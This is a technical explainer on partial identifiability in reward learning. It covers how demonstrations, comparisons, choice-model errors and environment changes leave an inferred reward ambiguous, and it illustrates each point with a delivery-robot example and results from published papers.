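The delivery robot was as unsure about lava after a thousand choices between the same two routes as it had been at the start. Some uncertainty about a reward comes from the kind of evidence, and more evidence of the same kind won't remove it. To isolate this uncertainty, researchers assume that the model of the principal is correct and the data are unlimited, then ask which rewards would still fit the data equally well. A reward is *identifiable* if no other reward would fit as well. In practice, wrong models and small samples add more uncertainty.

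In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what remains undecided for the main kinds of demonstrations and comparisons.

### Sorting rewards into groups

With unlimited data, an agent would know the exact probability of everything the principal might do or choose. Skalse and colleagues therefore treat a source of data as a function f that maps a reward to those probabilities. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish the two rewards. Grouping all the rewards that have the same value of f gives what they call the *invariance partition* of the source. The agent can learn which group contains the true reward, but not which reward in that group it is.

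In the delivery example, unlimited choices between the two routes would show that the principal picks route 1 88% of the time. That would rule out candidate A, which predicts 12%. Candidates B₀ (penalizes grass but not lava), B₁₀ (penalizes both) and C (rewards long journeys) all predict 88%, so no number of these choices could distinguish them.

Whether this matters depends on what the agent will do with the reward. Let g be the thing it will compute, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

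f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. If the robot will only ever choose between the same two routes, the ambiguity is harmless, because B₀, B₁₀ and C all favour route 1. If it may have to choose between a clean route and a short cut across lava, B₀ favours the short cut and the other two favour the clean route.

A better algorithm can't get around this, because every reward in a group would produce the same data. An algorithm that returns a single reward has selected it using a prior or an arbitrary detail of its design.

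### Potential shaping

Most of this theory *discounts* later rewards. It multiplies a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a delivery takes two steps, with a stop at a depot on the way. One reward function gives 0 for reaching the depot and 10 for completing the delivery, so the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Another gives 4.5 for reaching the depot and 5 for completing the delivery, so the return is 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. Someone who watches the principal make deliveries can't tell whether the principal values reaching the depot or only completing the delivery.

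These two rewards differ by *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state and changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the depot has a potential of 5, and the start and destination have a potential of 0. Arriving at the depot adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 5. The penalty for leaving comes one step later, so it is discounted to 4.5 at the start and cancels the gain.

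The same cancellation happens at every intermediate state of a longer trajectory. Over n steps from s₀ to sₙ, the return changes by γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the trajectory continues forever, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The returns of all complete trajectories from the same start therefore change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The principal's choices at the depot don't change either, because the return from every action available there falls by 5.

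### What each kind of evidence settles

Demonstrations can leave another ambiguity when an action has random results. The principal chooses the action before knowing which state will follow, so the choice depends on the reward only through its average over the possible next states. Skalse and colleagues use the term *S′-redistribution* for any change to the reward function that preserves this average for every state and action.

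| Evidence, in unlimited supply | Changes to the reward R that leave the evidence the same |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any R′ for which some function Ψ satisfies E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s), with equality exactly when a is optimal under R |
| Noisily rational policy | Potential shaping, and any R′ with E[R′(s, a, s′)] = E[R(s, a, s′)] |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments | None, except to steps that can't happen |
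| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping in which Φ is equal at all starting states, and changes to steps that no trajectory can reach |

An optimal policy shows which actions are best in each state, but not by how much. The function Ψ in the table is the value each state would have under the new reward, and the condition ensures that the same actions stay best. This result assumes that the principal sometimes takes each action that is tied for best. If the agent sees only trajectories, it also learns little about states that an optimal principal never visits. The rewards there can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to go there.

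A noisily rational principal takes every action some of the time, and the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. The two versions of this model, Boltzmann-rational actions and maximum causal entropy, can predict different frequencies for the same reward, as in the three-route example, but they leave exactly the same ambiguity about the reward.

Comparisons of *fragments*, which are pieces of a trajectory, can reveal the reward completely. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment in which nothing happens and the return is 0. If the principal prefers the step with probability p, its reward is

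R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p))

When β is 1 and the principal prefers the step to nothing 88% of the time, the step's reward is 2. This comparison would also settle the depot example, because a principal who gets 0 from reaching the depot would choose that step over nothing half the time, while one who gets 4.5 would choose it 99% of the time. It's hard, though, to ask a person to compare one movement of a robot with no movement and no time passing, which makes the result less useful.

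Comparisons of whole trajectories reveal differences in return, but not a constant added to every return. With unlimited data, they still determine more about the reward function than demonstrations do, because the principal can compare two trajectories in which the same action had different outcomes. With small samples, demonstrations often determine more, as in the rug example.

All of this assumes that the principal compares trajectories from different starting states with each other. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) gives the general condition for the Bradley-Terry model in terms of a graph, where a line joins every two items that somebody has compared. If the lines connect all the items, the scores are identifiable once one score, or the sum of the scores, is fixed. If the graph falls into separate pieces, each piece has its own unknown additive constant.

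People who rate a language model's answers usually compare answers to the same question, so each question can have its own constant, as in the earlier example of scores of 100 and 1. This does no harm when the model only has to pick the best answer to a given question. The graph doesn't fully describe what a neural network can learn, because the network also generalises between questions. Even so, *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that the network's scores are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

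### Why noisy choices reveal more than perfect ones

People who make mistakes can reveal more than people who don't, because their error rate shows how large the difference between two returns is. A principal who always picks the better option reveals only the order of the options. If three trajectories have returns of 1, 2 and 3, a perfect chooser makes the same choices as if the returns were 1, 2 and 100. A noisily rational chooser with β = 1 picks the best trajectory over the middle one 73% of the time in the first case and practically always in the second.

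The size of the gaps between returns matters when results are uncertain. Suppose a robot can get the middle result for certain, or take an action with a 40% chance of the best result and a 60% chance of the worst. With returns of 1, 2 and 3, the risky action is worth 1.8 on average, so the robot should take the certain 2. With returns of 1, 2 and 100, the risky action is worth 40.6, so the robot should take it. An agent that knows only the order of the returns can't decide between the two actions, even with every possible comparison and even in the environment where it learned.

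Perfect choices between fragments of different lengths sometimes reveal more than the order of the rewards. With a discount of 0.9, a principal who is indifferent between one step of action b and two steps of action a must value b 1.9 times as much as a (1 + 0.9). But Skalse and colleagues also constructed an environment where no such comparison helps, and any change to the rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero fits the choices equally well.

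Offering gambles is a more dependable way to learn how much better a perfect chooser finds one result than another. The principal might choose between a guaranteed middle result and various chances of the best and the worst. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that such preferences determine utilities up to a positive scale and a constant. Skalse and colleagues applied this to rewards, showing that preferences between gambles over trajectories determine a reward function up to a positive scale, potential shaping with equal Φ at all starting states, and the rewards on steps that can't be reached.

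The advantage of noisy choices depends heavily on the noise having the assumed form. The agent needs to see the principal choose between the same two options many times to estimate the error rate, and it needs to know β to turn that rate into a difference in reward. If the principal is tired and makes more mistakes, the agent will conclude that the options are closer in value than they are.

### Why the ambiguity is usually harmless in the same environment

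An agent rarely needs the exact reward. Potential shaping changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and S′-redistribution doesn't change the average reward of any action. Neither changes which of two policies is better, as long as the agent uses the reward in the environment where the principal gave the evidence.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that unlimited demonstrations from a noisily rational principal determine the full ranking of policies in the environment where the demonstrations were given. Demonstrations from an optimal principal determine the best policies but, except in trivial cases, not the ranking of the others. This can matter because training often stops at a policy that is good but not optimal. Two reward functions could have the same best policy but rank a slightly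 clumsy robot and a dangerous one differently.

### Why it can be serious in a new environment

Suppose an action leads to result x or result y with equal chance. One candidate reward gives 10 for x and 0 for y, and another gives the reverse. The action's expected reward is 5 under both, so a principal with either reward would take it equally often, and the agent could not tell the two apart from these choices however long it watched. If the alternative is a certain reward of 4, an agent using either candidate would also take the action.

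In deployment, x happens 90% of the time, so the candidate that gives 10 for x now values the action at 9, and the one that gives 10 for y values it at 1. The alternative is still worth 4, so an agent using the first candidate takes the action and an agent using the second refuses it.

Much more extreme candidates than these two also fit the demonstrations. Any pair of rewards that adds up to 10 does, including 1,000 for x and −990 for y. With rewards this extreme, even a small change in the probabilities can greatly change the action's expected reward. For example, rewards of −5,245 for x and 5,255 for y average 5 in training, but if x happens 51% of the time in deployment, the action's expected reward is −100.

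The *transfer theorem* of Skalse and colleagues makes this general. Let τ₁ be the probabilities of next states in training, τ₂ the probabilities in deployment, and R₁ the true reward. Choose any function L(s, a), however absurd. There is always a reward R₂ that differs from R₁ only by S′-redistribution under τ₁ and satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = L(s, a) under τ₂

for every state and action whose probabilities have changed. The proof sets up two linear equations for each action, one for its average in training and one for its average in deployment. They always have a solution, because two different probability distributions can't be multiples of each other. The theorem applies to demonstrations from all three models of the principal, since none of them reveals more than the average.

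Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot on a slippery grid. In training, when the robot tries to move right, it is equally likely to go right, up and right, or down and right. A reward of 1 for each of the three moves averages 1, but so does a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If the floor is no longer slippery, the robot goes straight right whenever it tries to move right, which earns a reward of 1 under the first scheme and a penalty of 1 under the second.

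The theorem describes the worst case and allows rewards of any size. If the agent knows that x and y are each worth between 0 and 10, then after a change from 50% to 51%, the action's value must be between 4.9 and 5.1. After the change to 90%, it could be anywhere from 1 to 9. So with a sensible limit on rewards, small changes to the environment are much less dangerous than the theorem suggests, but large changes are still a problem.

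The theorem also depends on rewards that vary with the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution isn't possible, but transfer still isn't safe, because the value of x and y then comes from the rewards the principal collects after arriving there. Suppose the action that leads to x has a 50% chance of reaching it in training, and the discount is 0.9. We add 10 to the reward of every action available in x and subtract 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 from the reward of the action that leads there. If there is no other way to reach x, the principal's behaviour in training stays the same. When the chance of x rises to 90%, the action's value is 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 4.5 = 3.6 higher under the changed reward than under the original.

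Changing the discount causes a similar problem. In the depot example, both rewards gave a return of 9. With a discount of 0.5, the reward of 0 then 10 has a return of 5, and the reward of 4.5 then 5 has a return of 7. If a direct route is worth 6, it is now the better choice under the first reward but not under the second. An engineer who trains an agent with a different discount from the principal's may therefore change which behavior is best under the inferred reward, even if nothing else changes.

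### Observing the principal in several environments

When one environment leaves x and y undecided, a different environment may settle them. If the agent sees that the principal values the action at 5 when x has a 50% chance and at 9 when it has a 90% chance, it has two equations:

0.5x + 0.5y = 5 and 0.9x + 0.1y = 9

The only solution is x = 10 and y = 0. Ratner and colleagues' method of writing one reward for each environment benefits from the same effect.

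Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out when this succeeds for rewards that depend on the state and action. They assume a principal who follows the maximum causal entropy model. In a single environment, every reward that fits the principal's policy π has the form

R(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

where v can be any function of the state. It represents how much the principal expects to gain from each state onwards, and the policy gives no direct information about it. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find, but the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers. The remaining 10 are the values of v.

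Now suppose the agent observes the same reward in a second environment, with different transition probabilities or a different discount. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if the two environments are *value-distinguishing*. This means that the equation

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every s and a

holds only when w or w̃ is the same in every state. The symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a simpler way to see the condition. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second would reshape the reward in exactly the same way, then the original and the reshaped reward fit both environments, and the agent can't tell them apart.

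Two environments are typically enough under these assumptions, but rewards that depend on the next state may require more. If an action can lead to three next states, two environments give only two equations for three unknown rewards.

The environments also need to differ enough to limit the effect of estimation errors. If x has a 51% chance in the second environment, the equations still have one solution, but an error of 0.1 in the estimated value of the action there changes the estimate of x by 5. With a 90% chance, the same error changes it by only 0.125. Cao and colleagues warned about this sensitivity, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured it with an angle between the transition laws of the two environments. A larger angle guarantees better transfer, whereas even nearly identical environments can pass a test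 that only checks whether the equations have a unique solution.

A deadline can sometimes replace a second environment. Just before the end, the principal cares only about the immediate reward and the value of the final state. Earlier, the principal also cares about rewards in the remaining time. Comparing early and late choices therefore separates immediate from future rewards. Cao and colleagues proved that this comparison identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the agent knows the value of each final state, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied states.

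### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Amin and Singh argued in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that some ambiguity, such as a constant added to every state's reward, is only a matter of how the reward is written down. The rest, which they called experimental, disappears if the learner can choose the right environments.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The person has an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks, such as a wish to be considerate to other drivers. Each task adds a known reward, such as a bonus for parking. Both rewards depend only on the state, and the person behaves optimally for their sum.

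If the agent can choose the tasks, it needs on the order of log(1/ε) demonstrations to find the unknown reward of every state to within ε. It gives the person a choice between staying in a state and moving to a reference state worth 0. By staying, the person shows that the unknown reward plus the task reward the agent has set is at least 0. The agent then adjusts the task reward and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values each time. If the unknown rewards start between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow each one to a range of about 0.002.

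The agent learns the sizes of the rewards as well as their order, even though the person makes no mistakes. It can do this because the task reward is a known amount that it can compare with the person's own rewards. The number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the number of states, since each demonstration shows what the person would do from every state. A single trajectory shows far less, and few real agents could change a person's environment and incentives this freely.

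In a more realistic version, the agent doesn't choose the tasks. It proposes a policy for each, and the person demonstrates the task only if the policy falls short by more than ε. Amin and colleagues proved that the agent will make at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is the number of unknown weights, even if an adversary picks the tasks. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidate weight vectors and acts on the vector at its centre. Each mistake rules out about half the ellipsoid, and the agent encloses the rest in a new one. With 10 weights between −1 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the explicit bound is about 1,065 mistakes. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε) for any method.

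An agent can make few mistakes without identifying the reward. If every task is the same, it can copy the first demonstration and never make another mistake, while learning nothing about the weights that the task doesn't involve. A delivery robot could work this way on dirt and grass for years, then make its first mistake on lava. The bound limits only the number of mistakes, so taking a slightly slow route counts the same as destroying the robot.

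In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses from a fixed list of environments, which is closer to what a robotics laboratory can offer. The agent first observes the expert in each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to add most to what it knows. After n rounds, the loss from using the inferred reward in any environment on the list is roughly proportional to 1/n. This rate doesn't depend on the length of the list, although the guaranteed length of the initial phase does. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

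For an environment that isn't on the list, the guarantee includes an error that more demonstrations can't reduce. This error comes from the parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals. For example, if the demonstrations all take place in laboratories without lava, they can't show how much weight the reward gives to lava.

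## When people do not choose as the model assumes

Watching a person in several environments narrows down the reward only if the agent knows how that person turns a reward into choices. The standard models assume that people choose well apart from random slips, but people also make systematic errors. They put off unpleasant tasks, misjudge probabilities and hold false beliefs about what their actions will do. An agent that mistakes such an error for a preference will infer the wrong reward.

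### One behaviour, three explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) modelled behaviour as the result of a reward and a *planner*, the procedure that turns the reward into a policy. The planner contains everything about how a person decides, including their biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward, some planner would turn it into that behaviour.

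Suppose the delivery robot's principal picks route 1 (3 units of time, no grass) over route 2 (1 unit of time, 1 unit of grass) 88% of the time. At least three explanations fit this behavior.

| Principal | Reward | How the principal decides | Probability of route 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | time −1, grass −4 | Favours higher reward (β = 1) | 0.88 |
| Perverse | time +1, grass +4 | Favours lower reward (β = −1) | 0.88 |
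| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Takes route 1 on 88% of trips out of habit | 0.88 |

The noisily rational and perverse principals behave identically because the choice formula contains only the product of β and the reward, which stays the same when both signs are reversed. This is true of every choice in every environment, so the agent can't resolve the ambiguity by watching the principal in a new environment. But the two explanations would lead a robot to act very differently. If it believed the principal was perverse, it would take long drives across lawns to please them.

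When many explanations fit, the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Given a program for the true pair, a program for the perverse pair needs only two extra minus signs. A program for the indifferent pair can use the true pair to compute what the person does, then define a planner that does the same thing whatever the reward. So neither program needs to be much longer than the one for the true pair.

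The true explanation is probably longer than the indifferent one, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to include the size of each effect. The claim about length is a conjecture, and it also depends on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which a single character stands for the true planner and reward function. But they would already have to know the true planner and reward function to choose that language.

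### Ruling out the absurd explanations

People attribute preferences and mistakes to each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and hoped that an agent given a few of these could infer the rest. In the delivery example, hardly anyone would object to assuming that β is positive, which rules out the perverse principal, or that people respond to the consequences of their choices, which rules out the indifferent one.

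This is a good reply to the absurd explanations but not to the sensible ones. Suppose the principal doesn't mind grass but wrongly believes that route 2 takes 5 units of time. Route 1 then seems better by 2, and the principal picks it 88% of the time. To distinguish this principal from one who dislikes grass, the robot has to know what the principal believes about route 2, which it can't learn from any general assumption about psychology.

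People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky, whose participants disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Learning the planner from data is also hard. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. In practice, designers have to choose a model of the person and accept that it will be partly wrong.

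### What people judge when they compare segments

Even a simple comparison requires such a choice. When a person watches two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one, most methods assume that they compare *partial return*, the reward collected during each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare *regret*, which is how far each segment falls short of the best available behaviour. When actions have predictable results,

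regret(σ) = V\*(start) − (reward collected in σ + V\*(end))

where σ is the segment and V\*(s) is the highest total reward obtainable from state s. The probability of preferring a segment follows the same logistic curve as before, with the advantage in regret in place of the advantage in reward.

For example, suppose a vehicle receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches its goal, and people compare two one-step segments, one towards the goal and one away from it. Both have a partial return of −1, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. The step towards the goal has a regret of 0, while the step away has a regret of 2 because the vehicle has wasted one step and needs another to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that people will prefer the step towards the goal 88% of the time.

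An agent that assumes partial return will wrongly conclude from these answers that a step towards the goal earns 2 more than a step away. It might settle on rewards of 2 and 0 respectively, and it could then earn more by pacing back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

The models also differ when luck is involved. Buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return. In its general form, regret compares the expected value of each action with that of the best action, so buying the ticket counts as a poor decision even if it wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and how the question is presented.

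If people do compare regret, unlimited comparisons are provably enough to identify the optimal policies. A segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so a complete set of comparisons reveals which segments are tied for best, and those contain all the optimal actions. The result holds with or without noise, but it doesn't guarantee the correct ranking of the other policies.

Knox and colleagues also proved that partial return can fail to identify the optimal policies in three situations:

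- The person never makes mistakes. As in the earlier example with returns of 1, 2 and 100, their choices reveal only the order of the results, which can't settle whether a gamble is worth taking.
- Episodes can end at different times. Adding 2 to the reward of every step doesn't affect comparisons between segments of equal length, but it turns a cost of 1 per step into a bonus of 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal.
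- Each segment is a single step and the agent doesn't know the discount. Comparisons of immediate rewards contain no information about it.

Skalse and colleagues proved that noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward completely, but their proof relies on knowing the discount and allowing comparisons with an empty fragment.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers judge a delivery game in which a van moved around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move cost 1 or 2, depending on the road surface. Reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Participants learned these values as amounts of money, played practice rounds, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After excluding people who seemed to misunderstand the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

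The average prediction loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the observed answer a probability of about 0.57, against 0.54 for partial return. The regret model fits better, but both models leave much of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

With training sets of roughly 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned with the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often, although the difference at 18 was not statistically significant. With about 180 or more, both models always did well. These results come from one game whose reward the participants had been taught, so they don't show how people judge when only they know what they want. Regret is also harder to compute, because V\* requires planning under every candidate reward. Knox and colleagues approximated V\* using a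 set of policies prepared in advance.

### Which wrong assumptions ruin the inferred reward

Some errors in the choice model do no lasting harm. If the principal has β = 2 and the agent assumes β = 1, then with unlimited data the agent will infer weights twice as large as the true ones, which rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and Abate proved that if the agent needs exactly the right ranking, a wrong value of β is the only kind of error that the noisily rational models are robust to. If the principal is careful in some states and careless in others, the agent can get the ranking wrong, because no single rescaling would correct the weights. A model that assumes perfect choices isn't robust to any error.

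Errors in the discount or the environment's dynamics are more serious. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that for nearly all choice models, either error can lead the agent to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how wrong the reward could be, using a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and never exceeds 1. No matter how small the error in the discount or dynamics, it is impossible to guarantee that this distance stays below 0.5, where the two rewards are almost unrelated.

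The depot example shows how a small error can matter so much. The principal's discount is 0.9, and a delivery by way of the depot has a return of 9. An agent that assumes a discount of 0.89 needs a reward for reaching the depot and a reward for completing the delivery that together give

depot reward + 0.89 × delivery reward = 9

One solution is a reward of 899 for reaching the depot and −1,000 for completing the delivery. If an engineer later corrects the discount to 0.9, the return falls to 899 − 900 = −1, and the agent switches to a direct route worth 6.

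A sensible limit on rewards makes this much less dangerous, as it does with changes in the environment. With rewards between −10 and 10, correcting the discount changes the return by at most 0.1. An agent that uses the wrong discount both to infer the reward and to plan in the same environment will still favour the actions the principal favoured, since it chose the reward to reproduce them. Errors in the dynamics work in a similar way, through the averages over next states in the slippery-grid example.

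Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. If a principal picks one of two options 50.1% of the time and the agent estimates 49.9%, the agent infers the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate proved that every continuous choice model has this weakness. Their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they expect to be rare, and a principal who barely cares loses little from the mistake. But if the agent rescales its inferred reward, it loses the information about how little the principal cared.

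### The worst case and the average case

Hong and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion by separating the worst case from the average case. They studied agents that pick the single most likely reward given a set of demonstrations.

In the worst case, an almost perfect model of how a person chooses can still produce a very wrong estimate of their reward. Suppose a person can choose any number between 0 and 1, and the agent has to infer whether they prefer low or high numbers. This person prefers low ones but chooses numbers extremely close to 0.9 far more often than the model predicts. If the range around 0.9 is narrow enough, this habit hardly affects their overall behaviour. But if the agent's only observation falls in that range, it will infer that the person prefers high numbers. Hong and colleagues proved that for any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, there is a possible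 person who differs from the model by as little as you like, and whose reward the agent gets badly wrong. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to coincide exactly with the observed actions.

For the average over possible sets of demonstrations, they proved that

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average model error

The model error is the divergence between the person's action probabilities and the model's, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c describes how sharply the likelihood peaks as the weights change. If the bound holds, a better model of the person reduces the error the agent can make.

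The bound requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Many simple biases seem to satisfy this, though Hong and colleagues found a small navigation problem where the condition fails. They also derived limits on the model error for a wrong discount or wrong dynamics, but these can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.89 and 0.9, the limit is 7.3, whereas a model that treated the person as choosing completely at random would have an error of at most 1.4.

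In their experiments, simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip, cared too little about the future, or had not finished learning the task. In each case, small errors in the model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also collected demonstrations from 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players didn't properly account for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Assuming near-perfect play gave a wrong estimate of where they were trying to land, and the estimate improved steadily as the model became more like the real players.

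Hong and colleagues assumed that exactly one reward fits the data best, and in their experiments the agent had to infer a single number. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems don't have a unique best fit. They also point out that squared error is a poor measure of harm, because doubling every weight changes the error a lot but doesn't change the ranking of policies. The results are compatible. A slightly wrong choice model usually does limited damage when designers restrict the agent to a few well-chosen weights, but nothing guarantees this when the reward is very flexible.

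Larger errors can leave an agent with a less accurate belief about the reward than its prior. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this in *Human irrationality*, where they simulated people with various biases and compared agents that knew the bias with agents that assumed noisy rationality. For example, a person who plans only four steps ahead may take a small nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. An agent that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the nearby reward is about as good as the larger one. Agents that knew the type of bias but not its strength often did much better.

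A known bias can even help an agent infer the reward. In one of Chan and colleagues' driving simulations, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four candidate rewards, so the agent learned almost nothing. A driver who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake, but only if the reward gave enough weight to speed. Watching this driver reduced the agent's uncertainty by about as much as ruling out two of the four candidates.

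### People whose preferences change as time passes

The standard models assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that *hyperbolic* discounting describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), so each step of delay reduces the value by a smaller proportion than the one before.

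*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym membership, with k = 1. The rewards are −1 for buying it, −16 for exercising, and 30 for the benefit afterwards. From home, the plan to buy it and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than doing nothing. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home.

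The person's behavior depends on how they handle this conflict. A *resolute* person keeps to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership and then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* person foresees that they would go home, so they never buy the membership. An agent that assumes exponential discounting might conclude that the naive person likes owning memberships.

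Knowing exactly how the person discounts would not solve the problem. Suppose we subtract 30 from the value of both options at the gym and add 15 to the value of buying the membership. A naive person's choices stay the same, because the penalty applies equally to both options at the gym, and from home it counts for half, which cancels the 15. But for an agent that plans with an exponential discount of 0.9, the value of buying and exercising falls from 8.9 to −3.1, so the agent would recommend joining the gym under the original reward and staying at home under the new one. Skalse and Abate proved that this kind of ambiguity arises in almost every environment where episodes end within a fixed number of steps, unless the person's discounting from now to the next step matches the agent's. Someone also has to decide whether the agent should serve the person as they were when they made the plan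 or as they are at the gym, because this can't be inferred from the choices.

### People who are still learning what they like

A new user of a film service might try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. An agent that treats these early choices as settled preferences will infer that the user likes all the genres about equally. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning what they like.

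Their answer depends on how the person learns. They first considered a *no-regret learner*, whose average loss compared with always choosing the best option shrinks to zero over time. An observer can do almost as well as this person by copying their latest choice, but can't recover the rest of the reward. If the person always watches thrillers, they may like only thrillers or like every genre equally. Either reward would make this behaviour optimal, so the observer can't tell whether the person would enjoy another genre if the service ran out of thrillers.

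The observer can learn much more from a person who gradually becomes noisily rational about their true preferences, because how often they choose each genre then indicates how much they like it. If the person learns quickly enough, the early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the data and the average error falls to zero. However, the guarantee is much weaker when the person rarely chooses some genres. Abdel Sadek and colleagues left open whether similar guarantees hold for predicting this person's policy or best choice.

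These guarantees are informative only for long histories. For a user who has made 12 choices among four genres, the 95% bound on sampling error allows each estimated frequency to be wrong by 1.12, which rules nothing out because a frequency must be between 0 and 1.

### Why a few choices can't test the choice model

An agent with plenty of varied data can check its assumptions about the person. It can repeat a question to see whether the person chooses consistently, or see whether their choices change after they learn more about the environment. If it has only a dozen choices, it needs nearly all of them to estimate the reward and has few left for these checks.

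In the results of Knox and colleagues, evidence about the choice model builds up slowly. The regret model's average advantage of 0.05 per answer would multiply the odds in its favour by only about 1.8 over 12 answers. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 60 answers, even if the reward were known. An agent that also has to infer the reward would need more, because it can often adjust the weights to make the wrong model fit.

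An agent that never questions its choice model will also be too confident. After two choices of route 1, the delivery robot was 98% sure that its principal minds grass. Suppose it had also given a prior probability of 0.1 to a principal who doesn't mind grass but thinks route 2 takes 5 units of time, and divided the rest equally between candidates A and B. Two choices of route 1 would then raise the probability of B to only 0.81, and a thousand to only 0.82. The robot could learn more by showing the principal how long route 2 really takes and offering the choice again, but that would use up a question it could have asked about lava.

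## What a handful of examples leaves undecided

Even if an agent's choice model is exactly right, ten yes-or-no answers leave most rewards undecided. Each answer provides at most one bit, so ten can distinguish at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses. If a reward has 64 weights, their signs alone can form 2⁶⁴ patterns, or about 18 billion billion. Ten answers therefore can't establish which features the principal likes and which they dislike, let alone how much.

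Real answers usually carry less than one bit of information. In the delivery example, the robot began with equal probabilities for candidates A and B, and the principal picked the better route 88% of the time. The first choice therefore carried about 0.47 bits. Ten answers with that error rate carry at most 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 hypotheses.

### Learning enough for one decision

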